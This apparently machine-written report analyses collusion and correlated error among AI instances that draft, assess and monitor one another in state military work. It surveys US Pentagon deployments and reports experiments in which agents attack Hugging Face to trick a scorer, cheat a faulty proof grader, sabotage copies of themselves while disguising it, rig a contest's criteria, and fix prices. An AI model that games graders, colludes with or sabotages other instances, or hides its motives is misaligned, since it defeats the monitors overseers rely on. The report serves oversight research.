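# Collusion among AI instances that hold command, intelligence and monitoring roles in a state

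## What must be true for one AI instance to watch another?

A state that uses AI systems for military or administrative work can also use AI systems to check that work, much as ministries already have one official review another, but at lower cost. One risk is collusion, in which the system doing the work and the one checking it cooperate against the officials who assigned their roles. A more mundane risk is that both systems make the same mistake and nobody notices.

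An imaginary defence ministry has three AI systems on one staff. The first drafts a plan to strike a suspected weapons depot. The second writes the intelligence assessment that identifies the building as a depot. The third reads both documents and either passes the plan to a commander or flags a problem. If all three systems run the same trained model, and that model tends to mistake a certain type of grain store for a depot, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the commander has no independent check on it.

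A base model is the trained model from which a developer makes one or more deployed AI systems. An instance is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and information, so the drafter, the assessor and the reviewer are three instances. Instances that run the same trained model are copies, even if they hold different posts. A monitor is an instance, a person or a program that checks an instance's work and can flag or block it. The three posts in the example are interlocking roles, meaning that their holders depend on one another for information, approval or review.

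Copies are likely to be common, mostly because of cost. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. They also expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models, since few organisations can afford to train the best ones.

### Why use a monitor that nobody fully trusts?

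Untrusted monitoring means using a model as a monitor even though it might have aims its overseers do not share. The alternative is a weaker model that overseers have good grounds to trust, perhaps because it is too limited to pursue a plan of its own. But a weaker model may miss what a stronger model is doing. In the strike example, a small model could confirm that the coordinates in the plan match those in the assessment, but it might not see that the assessment misreads a thermal image if it lacks the skill to follow the argument. A human analyst could follow the argument, though probably not as fast as instances produce documents. Hammond and colleagues write that if progress continues at its current rate, safety schemes will have to scale about as fast as the AI systems themselves. That pushes overseers towards using strong models as monitors, whether or not anyone can vouch for them.

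Even with a strong monitor, the ministry still has to check some things by hand. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues about AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. When the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the independently verified data that evaluators need by more than half.

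Untrusted monitoring rests on two assumptions. The first is that monitors don't fail for the same reason as each other or as the instance they watch. The second is that they don't cooperate with that instance. These assumptions are easy to confuse because running one model in every post threatens both, but either can fail without the other. Loyal copies of one model can share a blind spot, and unrelated models with different blind spots can still cooperate if their aims happen to be compatible.

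Researchers disagree about how hard it is to secure the second assumption. Hammond and colleagues argue that oversight schemes tend to depend crucially on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion immediately undermines such schemes. They cite Eric Drexler's opposing view, from 2022, that overseers could avoid collusion fairly easily by restricting the systems' communication channels, architectures, training data and objectives. They reply that very few studies have tested how well oversight schemes withstand collusion. A ministry that buys one model for every post also has fewer of Drexler's options. Its instances share an architecture and training data, so it can vary only their channels and instructions.

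### Three kinds of joint failure

Correlated error occurs when several instances make the same mistake from a shared cause, without intent. The grain store is one example. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives another invented example, this one civilian. A bank has five specialised agents watching for fraud, all adapted from one base model, and fraudsters find a phrasing that this model consistently misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, where agents read each other's output and adopt a confident mistake. Hiding the assessor's conclusion from the reviewer may prevent conformity, but it won't correct a blind spot that both already had.

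In tacit coordination, instances act together without exchanging messages, because each expects the others to choose as it does. Suppose the drafter and the reviewer both favour keeping an operation going, which the officials have not asked for. The drafter understates the danger to civilians because it expects the reviewer, a copy of itself, to let the understatement through. The reviewer lets it through because it likewise expects the drafter to choose as it does. They exchange nothing except the plan. In collusion by messages, the instances do communicate about what they are going to do, either openly or in some disguised form.

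Collusion here means instances cooperating, through messages or tacitly, against the interests of those who assigned their roles. Plenty of tacit coordination is harmless, as when two instances independently choose the same file name. Other definitions are often narrower. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) sets out a common one with three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. This fits a price cartel, whose members would otherwise compete, better than it fits copies of one AI. Hammond and colleagues observe that intent may be hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems, and that systems whose interests already align can collude without any rivalry to overcome. The 2026 paper also drops mutual benefit, citing the recent attack by OpenAI's test agents on the software platform Hugging Face,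 and requires only that someone outside the group end up worse off. This emphasis on harm seems right for a commander, who needs to know whether the reviewer was still working for the ministry when it passed the plan, much more than whether it gained anything by doing so.

The three failures can look identical to the commander, because in each one a bad plan comes with a supporting assessment and a clean review. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information has passed between the systems making them or a common cause has shaped both, and copies always have a common cause. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems. Investigators of a human cartel may find the minutes of a meeting, but AI systems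 with shared training data and similar designs produce patterns that look like coordination when there is none. When AI is put to a new use, investigators may also have no record of how systems behave when they aren't coordinating, and so nothing to compare those patterns with.

An experimenter can separate coordination from plain similarity by changing the incentives. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which instances of language models answered open-ended questions, such as naming a city, under three sets of incentives. Some instances had only to give a valid answer, others were rewarded for matching a second instance, and a third group was rewarded for differing from it. Agreement in the first condition measures similarity, since matching earns nothing there, and any rise above that level when matching is rewarded is coordination.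 Agreement rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was rewarded, so the models were doing more than repeating a habit. A ministry reviewing last year's approvals can't use this method, because it has records from only one condition and can't change the incentives and ask again.

### What correlation costs

A hypothetical example shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose three monitors review every plan, each misses 10% of the bad ones, and one flag is enough to stop a plan. If the monitors fail independently, a bad plan gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same plans, 10% of bad plans get through, the same as with one monitor.

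Most real groups will fall between fully independent monitors and monitors that act as one. If the three monitors act as one on half of the plans and independently on the rest, about 5% of bad plans get through (half of 10% plus half of 0.1%), which is fifty times the rate for independent monitors. Even if they act as one on only a tenth of the plans, about 1.1% get through, eleven times the independent rate.

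The effective number of monitors is how many fully independent monitors a group of correlated ones is worth. For n monitors whose errors have an average pairwise correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation r is 0 when one monitor's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when the monitors always err on the same plans. If n monitors err independently, the variance of their average error is proportional to 1/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of monitors is the number of independent monitors whose average error would have the same variance, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

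| Monitors (n) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Ten monitors with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only about 2. Kohli, who credits the formula to Kish's work of 1965, points out that a group's effective number of monitors cannot exceed 1/r, however many it has. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent information sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A value of 0.5 is plausible for AI, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 among three leading judges from different developers.

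Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The ten invented monitors, for example, act as one on half of the plans, so r = 0.5 and the effective number is 1.8. If they were 1.8 independent monitors, each with a 10% miss rate, about 1.5% of bad plans would get past all of them. The true figure is 5%, because on half of the plans the ten monitors are no better than one.

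Estimating r is difficult partly because monitors can agree often without their errors being correlated. Two excellent monitors agree nearly all the time because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the same correction to repeated judgments by one model, therefore computes r separately for items with correct and with incorrect responses, since pooling them would make an accurate model look heavily correlated. A ministry would likewise need to measure r separately for bad plans and sound plans, and it may have too few bad plans to do so. With twenty known bad plans and a 10% miss rate, each monitor would miss about two. If two monitors missed the same two plans, it would be nearly impossible to tell from that evidence whether the cause was chance or a shared weakness.

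A monitor can also share its errors with the instance it watches, and this may be the worse problem. If a drafter produces 100 faulty plans, 60 of them because of a blind spot in the base model, and a copy of the drafter reviews them, the copy might miss those 60 and 10% of the other 40, letting 64 through. The same reviewer would miss only about 10% in a test built from human planners' mistakes. The rates differ because many of the drafter's mistakes come from a blind spot the copy shares, which makes a copy the monitor least suited to catching them.

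This arithmetic does not apply to collusion. With correlated error, the share of bad plans that gets past every monitor cannot exceed the miss rate of the best single monitor, which was 10% in the first example. Collusion removes that limit, so three monitors that catch 90% of honest mistakes might still pass every plan on which they cooperate with the drafter. Their miss rate on ordinary tests would not predict this.

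### Which remedy fits which failure

Signal jamming means withholding information that instances could use to signal to each other, or adding noise to it. It is aimed at collusion by messages, but it may also weaken tacit coordination that depends on a cue both instances can see. To do this, Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the situation, or reporting others' actions late and only in aggregate. They concede that limiting communication also hinders legitimate cooperation, and a reviewer who sees less of the file will presumably catch fewer honest mistakes.

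Paraphrasing means rewording a message before passing it on, so that only its plain meaning survives. It addresses collusion through signals hidden in the choice of words, but it leaves false content, such as a misidentified grain store, unchanged.

Diversity means giving connected posts to different base models, or to a mix of models, people and fixed programs. It mainly guards against correlated error. It should also make tacit coordination harder, because an instance has less basis for predicting that a different model or a person will choose as it does. In the strike example, the reviewer could be a model from another developer, or a human analyst who looks at the image before reading the assessment. Diversity does less to prevent collusion through messages, since two different models can still communicate.

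## Which command, intelligence and monitoring work do states give to AI?

The United States military uses AI to propose action, assess intelligence and check what others have done, the three kinds of work in the imaginary ministry. Its officials rarely disclose which trained model does which job, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the AI that drafts something and the AI that reviews it are copies of the same model. The deployments described below are all American and do not show how China, the United Kingdom or NATO fill similar posts. A comparison would need the same kind of official evidence from each.

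The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War and now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's AI office therefore became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but its programmes continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### The office portal

GenAI.mil is a web portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini, and the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps all made it their preferred platform for generative AI, according to the Pentagon's Joint Tactical Networking Center. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August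 2026. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the top security grade for sensitive but unclassified information.

According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million people had used the GenAI.mil portal by May 2026 and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps. In September, a senior official claimed that the portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

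Most of this work seems to be paperwork. The Pentagon offers ChatGPT for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the user decides what to do with the answer. Some of this paperwork matters for oversight, however. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials who use the department's AI portal to write reports to Congress, which relies on such reports to check the department.

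Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude to the portal. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal district judge ruled against that designation in late August, but the two models added to the portal a few days later did not include Claude.

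### Targeting and intelligence

The best-documented command work is done with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other classified data. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that before the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Maven, with Claude built in, produced hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also analyses the results of strikes afterwards. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Guardian, reports that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Maven therefore does both command and intelligence work, along with some work that looks like monitoring.

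People approve the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). But American and Israeli forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because reviewers can work in parallel and planners had drawn up at least part of the list before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target and that mistakes will follow. *Beyond Targeting* also describes an earlier demonstration in which an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003,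 leaving far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't released the findings of its inquiry, so Minab shouldn't be treated as a known failure of one AI system to check another. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, someone may have flagged the problem and been overruled. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

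It is also unclear which model does this work now. The administration barred Anthropic's technology hours before the bombing began and gave agencies six months to remove it, a deadline that would have fallen around the end of August. Maven has continued to spread. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools in Maven during the first two weeks of the war and still uses about half of them. The count comes from one official, who spoke to one outlet. One tool summarised diplomatic cables that might affect the command's access to bases and airspace. Another gave its commander a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken four or five people hours. Some of the command's data also appears on the dashboard of Central Command's commander, so one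 headquarters now relies on data from another's systems. These roles interlock like those in the strike example, although nobody has said publicly which models fill them.

Other suppliers sell intelligence agents. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes agents that compare imagery, sensor data and news reports and mark what is uncertain. US Special Operations Command used them on unclassified data in an exercise in Europe. Danti claims the platform kept information moving to NATO allies during the exercise. Operators can question the evidence before writing their reports. Danti doesn't say which AI model the agents use.

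Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, would bring intelligence and command work closer together. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The Pentagon says that people will keep authority over targeting decisions. It also promised rigorous testing and evaluation, so the launch does not show that commanders already depend on the system. According to the Potomac Officers Club, Agent Network builds on Palantir's command software and Lumbra's technology for coordinating agents. The Pentagon described its partners as established AI companies and newer entrants, which does not identify the model that reads the intelligence or the one that writes the options.

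### The May agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover the department's classified networks, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Their stated purposes are to combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions. The Financial Express noted that officials gave little detail about what the AI tools would do. OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

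The eight suppliers may be offering fewer than eight base models. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are mainly cloud companies, which can host models that others have trained, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Secretary in July. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked how the department decides which model to use for a given purpose, what tests it runs to compare models, and how it validates targeting information that AI generates. Similar questions would help establish whether an AI reviewing a piece of work is a copy of the AI that drafted it. Warren also complained that Congress and the public had received no meaningful detail about the contracts or their safeguards.

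On 27 October, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered a review of how commercial AI and cloud services get onto classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The review may take a year.

### Gatekeeping and network defence

Classifying a document determines who may read it. In the United States, designated officials make the original decision that information is secret. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will eventually become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all such decisions, according to Lawrence (2026), *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The Air Force has 180 days, until early April 2027,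 and the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security oversees the trial, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*.

The Air Force has described a classification system with hundreds of classifying officials, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. But an AI system that classifies a document too highly could also keep it from an official, or another AI instance, who needs it to check an assessment. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, warned that misclassification could happen faster with AI and asked what checks would catch it. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when asked which models the trial would use.

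Army Cyber Command has gone further with AI agents than most. It began in April 2026 with agents for a handful of roles and has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command's missions are to secure and defend the Army's network and to attack other networks. Its leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was in the loop for all of this work and that people checked the agents daily. His staff are deciding which tasks the agents can do alone. The Army also plans to pay two companies to develop agents that autonomously detect and respond to malicious activity on its networks.

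The same command is also working with a defence nonprofit, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, on a tool code-named ECHOTRIBBLE that would attack adversaries' computer systems. The nonprofit's project page specifies that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Operators could set in advance what triggers an attack. Nobody has shown publicly that a working version exists.

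The Pentagon has few people overseeing this work. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which relays findings from Congress's audit office. The division doesn't review individual strikes or documents, but the department would need staff like these to find out how often copies of an AI check each other's work.

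### The deployments by role

| Role | System and work | Status in late 2026 | Model | Network or data | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Maven: target lists, rankings, weapon suggestions | In use | Claude in early 2026; unclear since | Classified data | Commanders approve strikes |
| Command | Agent Network: options for commanders | Launched, with testing promised | Undisclosed | Intelligence and operational systems | Commanders keep targeting decisions |
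| Command | ECHOTRIBBLE: cyber attack | Planned | Undisclosed | Adversaries' networks | Operators set triggers; minimal oversight after that |
| Intelligence | Maven: data analysis and summaries | In use | Claude in early 2026; unclear since | Classified data | Staff and commanders read the output |
| Intelligence | Danti: comparison of sources | In use, by the company's account | Undisclosed | Unclassified data in the exercise | Operators write the reports |
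| Monitoring | Maven: strike results and legal grounds | In use, by press accounts | Unclear whether Claude did this part | Classified data | Undisclosed |
| Monitoring | ACME: classification | Trial due by April 2027 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Officials decide today; the trial's procedure is undisclosed |
| Monitoring and command | Army cyber agents: defence and attack | In use and expanding | Undisclosed | The Army's part of the Pentagon network | People check all work for now |
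| Any | GenAI.mil: office documents | In use | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Impact Level 5 | The user |
| Any | May agreements | Signed; uses mostly undisclosed | Eight suppliers; models for each use undisclosed | Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Undisclosed |

### Has one model been on both sides of a check?

The public evidence doesn't establish this for any of these deployments. Maven comes closest, because it suggested targets and then analysed the strikes on them while Claude was part of it. But Maven is a platform with many components, and the accounts that Anews and The Decoder relay attribute both jobs to the system as a whole. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* attributes both to Claude itself, but it gives no source for that detail and may be loosely summarising the same reporting. It is also unclear whether the analysis of strikes served as a check on the choice of targets. Staff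 could have used it only to decide whether to strike again, while human analysts judged separately whether the target was the right one.

If one instance of Claude had mistaken the grain store for a depot, and another had then examined images of the rubble, the second might have recorded a destroyed depot. An analyst who read only that record would have counted the strike as a success. This is conjecture about Maven, but it shows why an investigator should ask which model was used at each step and whether the people who assessed the damage had seen the original images.

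GenAI.mil is a more mundane and probably much more common case. For more than eight months, the portal offered Gemini but neither of the rivals it added later. If an officer drafted a plan there and a colleague used the portal to review it, both used Gemini. The portal has well over a million users, so it would be surprising if this had never happened. That would not prove that copies of the same model reviewed each other, because Google makes several versions of Gemini and the two sessions may have run different ones. The department also had not formally assigned these instances to be drafter and reviewer.

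Buyers can also lose track of which model they have. Palantir sells Maven, but Anthropic trained the model inside it, so a ministry that buys a planning tool from one company and a review tool from another could get the same base model in both. According to ExecutiveBiz, Danti's chief executive said that the value of his product shouldn't depend on "whichever model is best this quarter". That makes sense for customers who want the product to keep working, but if it means that a supplier can change the underlying model, two tools that ran different models in spring might run the same one by autumn.

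### What pushes towards one model?

Accreditation is one pressure toward using fewer models. Pentagon leaders said that Grok would reach GenAI.mil in early 2026, and they announced ChatGPT in February, but both arrived only at the end of August. Officials haven't explained the delay, and contracts or engineering may have contributed as much as security approval. But if each approval covers one model on one network, a ministry needs nine approvals to use three models on three networks, and only three to use one model on all of them. While staff wait for a new model to arrive, they use the ones they already have.

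The review that Michael ordered in October will consider whether several parts of the department could share one security approval. Sharing could help small suppliers, who would no longer have to repeat the process for every customer, but it could also let the first approved model spread to every office before a second one is ready. Which effect is stronger will depend on how fast the second supplier gets approval. The review has not yet produced a report.

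Sharing data encourages the use of common platforms. The Pentagon's AI office runs data programmes that cover 800 sources and reach about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), and officials expect every part of the department to share its data. The managers of Agent Network also want to offer agents through one common network so that units don't each build their own tools, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. A common platform can host many models, so this isn't yet a move towards a single model, but a team in a hurry will probably use the model that the platform offers first. Transportation Command's specialists had 24 hours to produce the first version of each tool, which left little time to compare suppliers. Even if the models differ, a common platform may give them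 all the same records, which limits what a monitor can notice.

Cost is harder to document because the department hasn't published its contract terms. A second model means more testing, more staff training and another contract to manage, and its benefit shows only when the first model makes a mistake. Habit also discourages adding a second model. According to Anews, a person familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the AI platform, and that the administration could use government powers to keep the technology if Anthropic tried to cut off access.

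### What pushes against it?

The department's stated policy is to avoid depending on one supplier. In its May release it promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and it now has three models on the unclassified portal and agreements with eight companies for classified work. Some contractors also favour mixtures. Scale AI, which develops military planning agents, proposes teams of agents with different tools and reasoning engines (Tadross and Jonker, 2026, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*). Tadross and Jonker work for the company and are describing its plans, so this is weak evidence of what the Pentagon runs.

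The dispute with Anthropic gave the Pentagon a practical reason to want suppliers it could replace, since it had to plan for losing a model that its commanders were using in a war. But the dispute also left it with one fewer model to choose from. If Claude had joined GenAI.mil as planned, the portal's users might have been able to check one model's answers against another's months earlier.

None of this amounts to a policy on which models check each other's work. In its May release the department said that having several suppliers gives it flexibility, and Warren cites reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept their terms. A second supplier can serve either purpose without reviewing the first one's work. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* does suggest that users can now cross-check answers by getting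 "a first, second and third opinion". It describes this as an option, so an officer in a hurry can still draft and review with the same model. Even if users consult three models, the opinions may not be independent.

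## Have copies of one model acted together against instructions?

They have, at least once on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other made contact during a security evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, writes in the same report that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

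Most of those agents were copies of one unreleased model. In other studies, however, copies have reported each other for cheating and sabotaged each other when their tasks conflicted. None of this evidence comes from AI systems working in a military or a ministry. Several of the best-known results also show either a broken instruction or cooperation, but not both.

### A hundred copies and a faulty grader

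Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, from September 2026, began as a study of teamwork. Its six researchers did not set out to test whether agents would cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They ran 100 agents on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Each agent had a mathematical persona and its own workspace. The agents could write on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, which automatically published every proof the grader accepted.

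The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and reject the work. Only the grader enforced this, and it had a flaw. In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then a stuck agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The library published them alongside the real ones, other agents copied the trick, and 27 minutes later the group had passed off the remaining 34 problems as solved.

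Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that the researchers sorted the 100 agents into four groups. Nine ignored the rule and cheated, 5 hesitated and then cheated, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 copies that knew about the flaw, 24 (about 63%) kept to the rule and 14 (about 37%) broke it. The share that resisted a real temptation may be lower than 63%, since some objectors may have found out about the flaw only when few problems were left to steal.

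The agents that changed their minds did so because they saw false proofs enter the library without penalty, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They also had a competitive reason to cheat, since each problem locked permanently to whoever submitted first. An honest agent could work on a proof for some time and then lose the problem to a cheat who had done far less work. Some of the agents that started cheating also sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the flaw they were using.

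The objectors outnumbered the cheats but failed to stop them. Clark quotes the researchers' explanation that the objectors had no means of enforcement. They could not dispute another agent's claim, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Several complained to the organisers through a feedback channel, but nobody read it during the run. The objectors also had little time, because the cheats finished the remaining problems in less than half an hour.

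Some protests probably helped the cheats. One agent announced that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored order, and another posted a warning, filed a report and quit. Each unsolved problem went to the first agent to submit anything the grader would accept, so every honest agent that stopped work left more problems open to the cheats. The equivalent in the strike example would be a reviewer that correctly identifies the grain store but only writes a warning in a log that the commander doesn't open until the next day.

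Cutting off communication would probably have meant fewer cheats, because only one agent is known to have found the flaw unaided and the others largely learned it from the library or from messages. The Next Web argues that this would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. It seems right about the audit, because the objectors discovered the fraud by reading the same library.

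It is also doubtful that the instances that cheated were colluding. They were competing for credit, and the cheating spread mostly because they imitated each other's successful submissions. Whether or not they colluded, the organisers ended up with 34 worthless proofs.

The behaviour recurred in independent runs, according to The Next Web, so it wasn't a one-off. The exact split between groups is a less reliable guide to other settings, because at least one objector guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test its conduct. An agent that suspects a test may behave better, which could have raised the number of objectors.

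### Copies with conflicting tasks

In the DeepMind study, every agent had the same goal, a list of solved problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one model had tasks that could not all succeed. The researchers started three instances and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had any indication that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each for every model tested.

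With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out of the system and sometimes disguised their own sabotage as another instance's. This suggests that sharing a base model is not enough to make instances take each other's side.

How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts either ended when one instance locked out the rest or never ended. But in a number of episodes the Mythos models first won by force and only later reversed what they had done and made a truce, so greater capability did not simply make the instances more peaceful.

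In many of the truces, the instances did as an overseer would hope. They worked out that they had received contradictory orders, removed their sabotage, apologised and asked for a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 episodes they settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. In one case the instance working in the programming language Rust proposed neutral-sounding criteria that it expected to win on, and reminded itself not to look as though it was choosing them for that reason.

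This last outcome would worry a ministry more than the sabotage, because someone will notice the damage that sabotage leaves. Officials sometimes give two posts opposing tasks on purpose, so that one argues for a strike and the other looks for reasons against it. If AI instances hold both posts and privately negotiate a compromise, the commander receives a single agreed recommendation and never learns that the reviewer dropped its objections. That counts as collusion only if it harms the people who assigned the roles, as it probably would here. Anthropic's instances had no such adversarial roles, so the experiment shows only that copies can trade away their instructions to end a conflict.

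### Prices, names and queues

Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

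Economists would call the first result a cartel, but the agents were not disobeying. They had been told to make money, and a price floor makes money. It would hurt the customers, who had not assigned the agents their roles. The experiment therefore shows that copies will quickly cooperate when doing so helps them follow their instructions, but not that they will cooperate against instructions.

The result without a channel is harder to interpret. The agents may have coordinated tacitly, or they may have reacted to the same list in the same way because they were very similar. A run with agents built on different base models, or one in which sellers could not see each other's prices, would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic's account includes neither comparison.

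Copies of one model can make the same choice simply because they are similar, without cooperating or breaking an instruction. In an early version of a test in which agents had to build a computer game together, 30 copies started at the same moment and 18 of them gave the same name, "mvp-game-loop", to their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. Nobody had told them to match or to differ, and they gained nothing by matching. Asked for short stories with no guidance on the subject, several agents in several runs also came up with the same title.

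Acting alike can also leave every copy worse off. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which cut their rewards. In another test, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and each tried to get ahead by sending repeated requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

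The pricing game and the prisoner's dilemma both reward cooperation over time, and in both the agents were copies that could communicate. But the agents formed a cartel in the pricing game and betrayed each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The contrast suggests that a ministry could not predict whether its instances will cooperate just from knowing that they are copies.

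### Would a reviewer protect another AI from shutdown?

In all of these experiments, the agents were colleagues or rivals. A monitor has a different job, because its verdict can have consequences for the instance it reviews. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by a team led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether a model in that position will protect another model without being asked.

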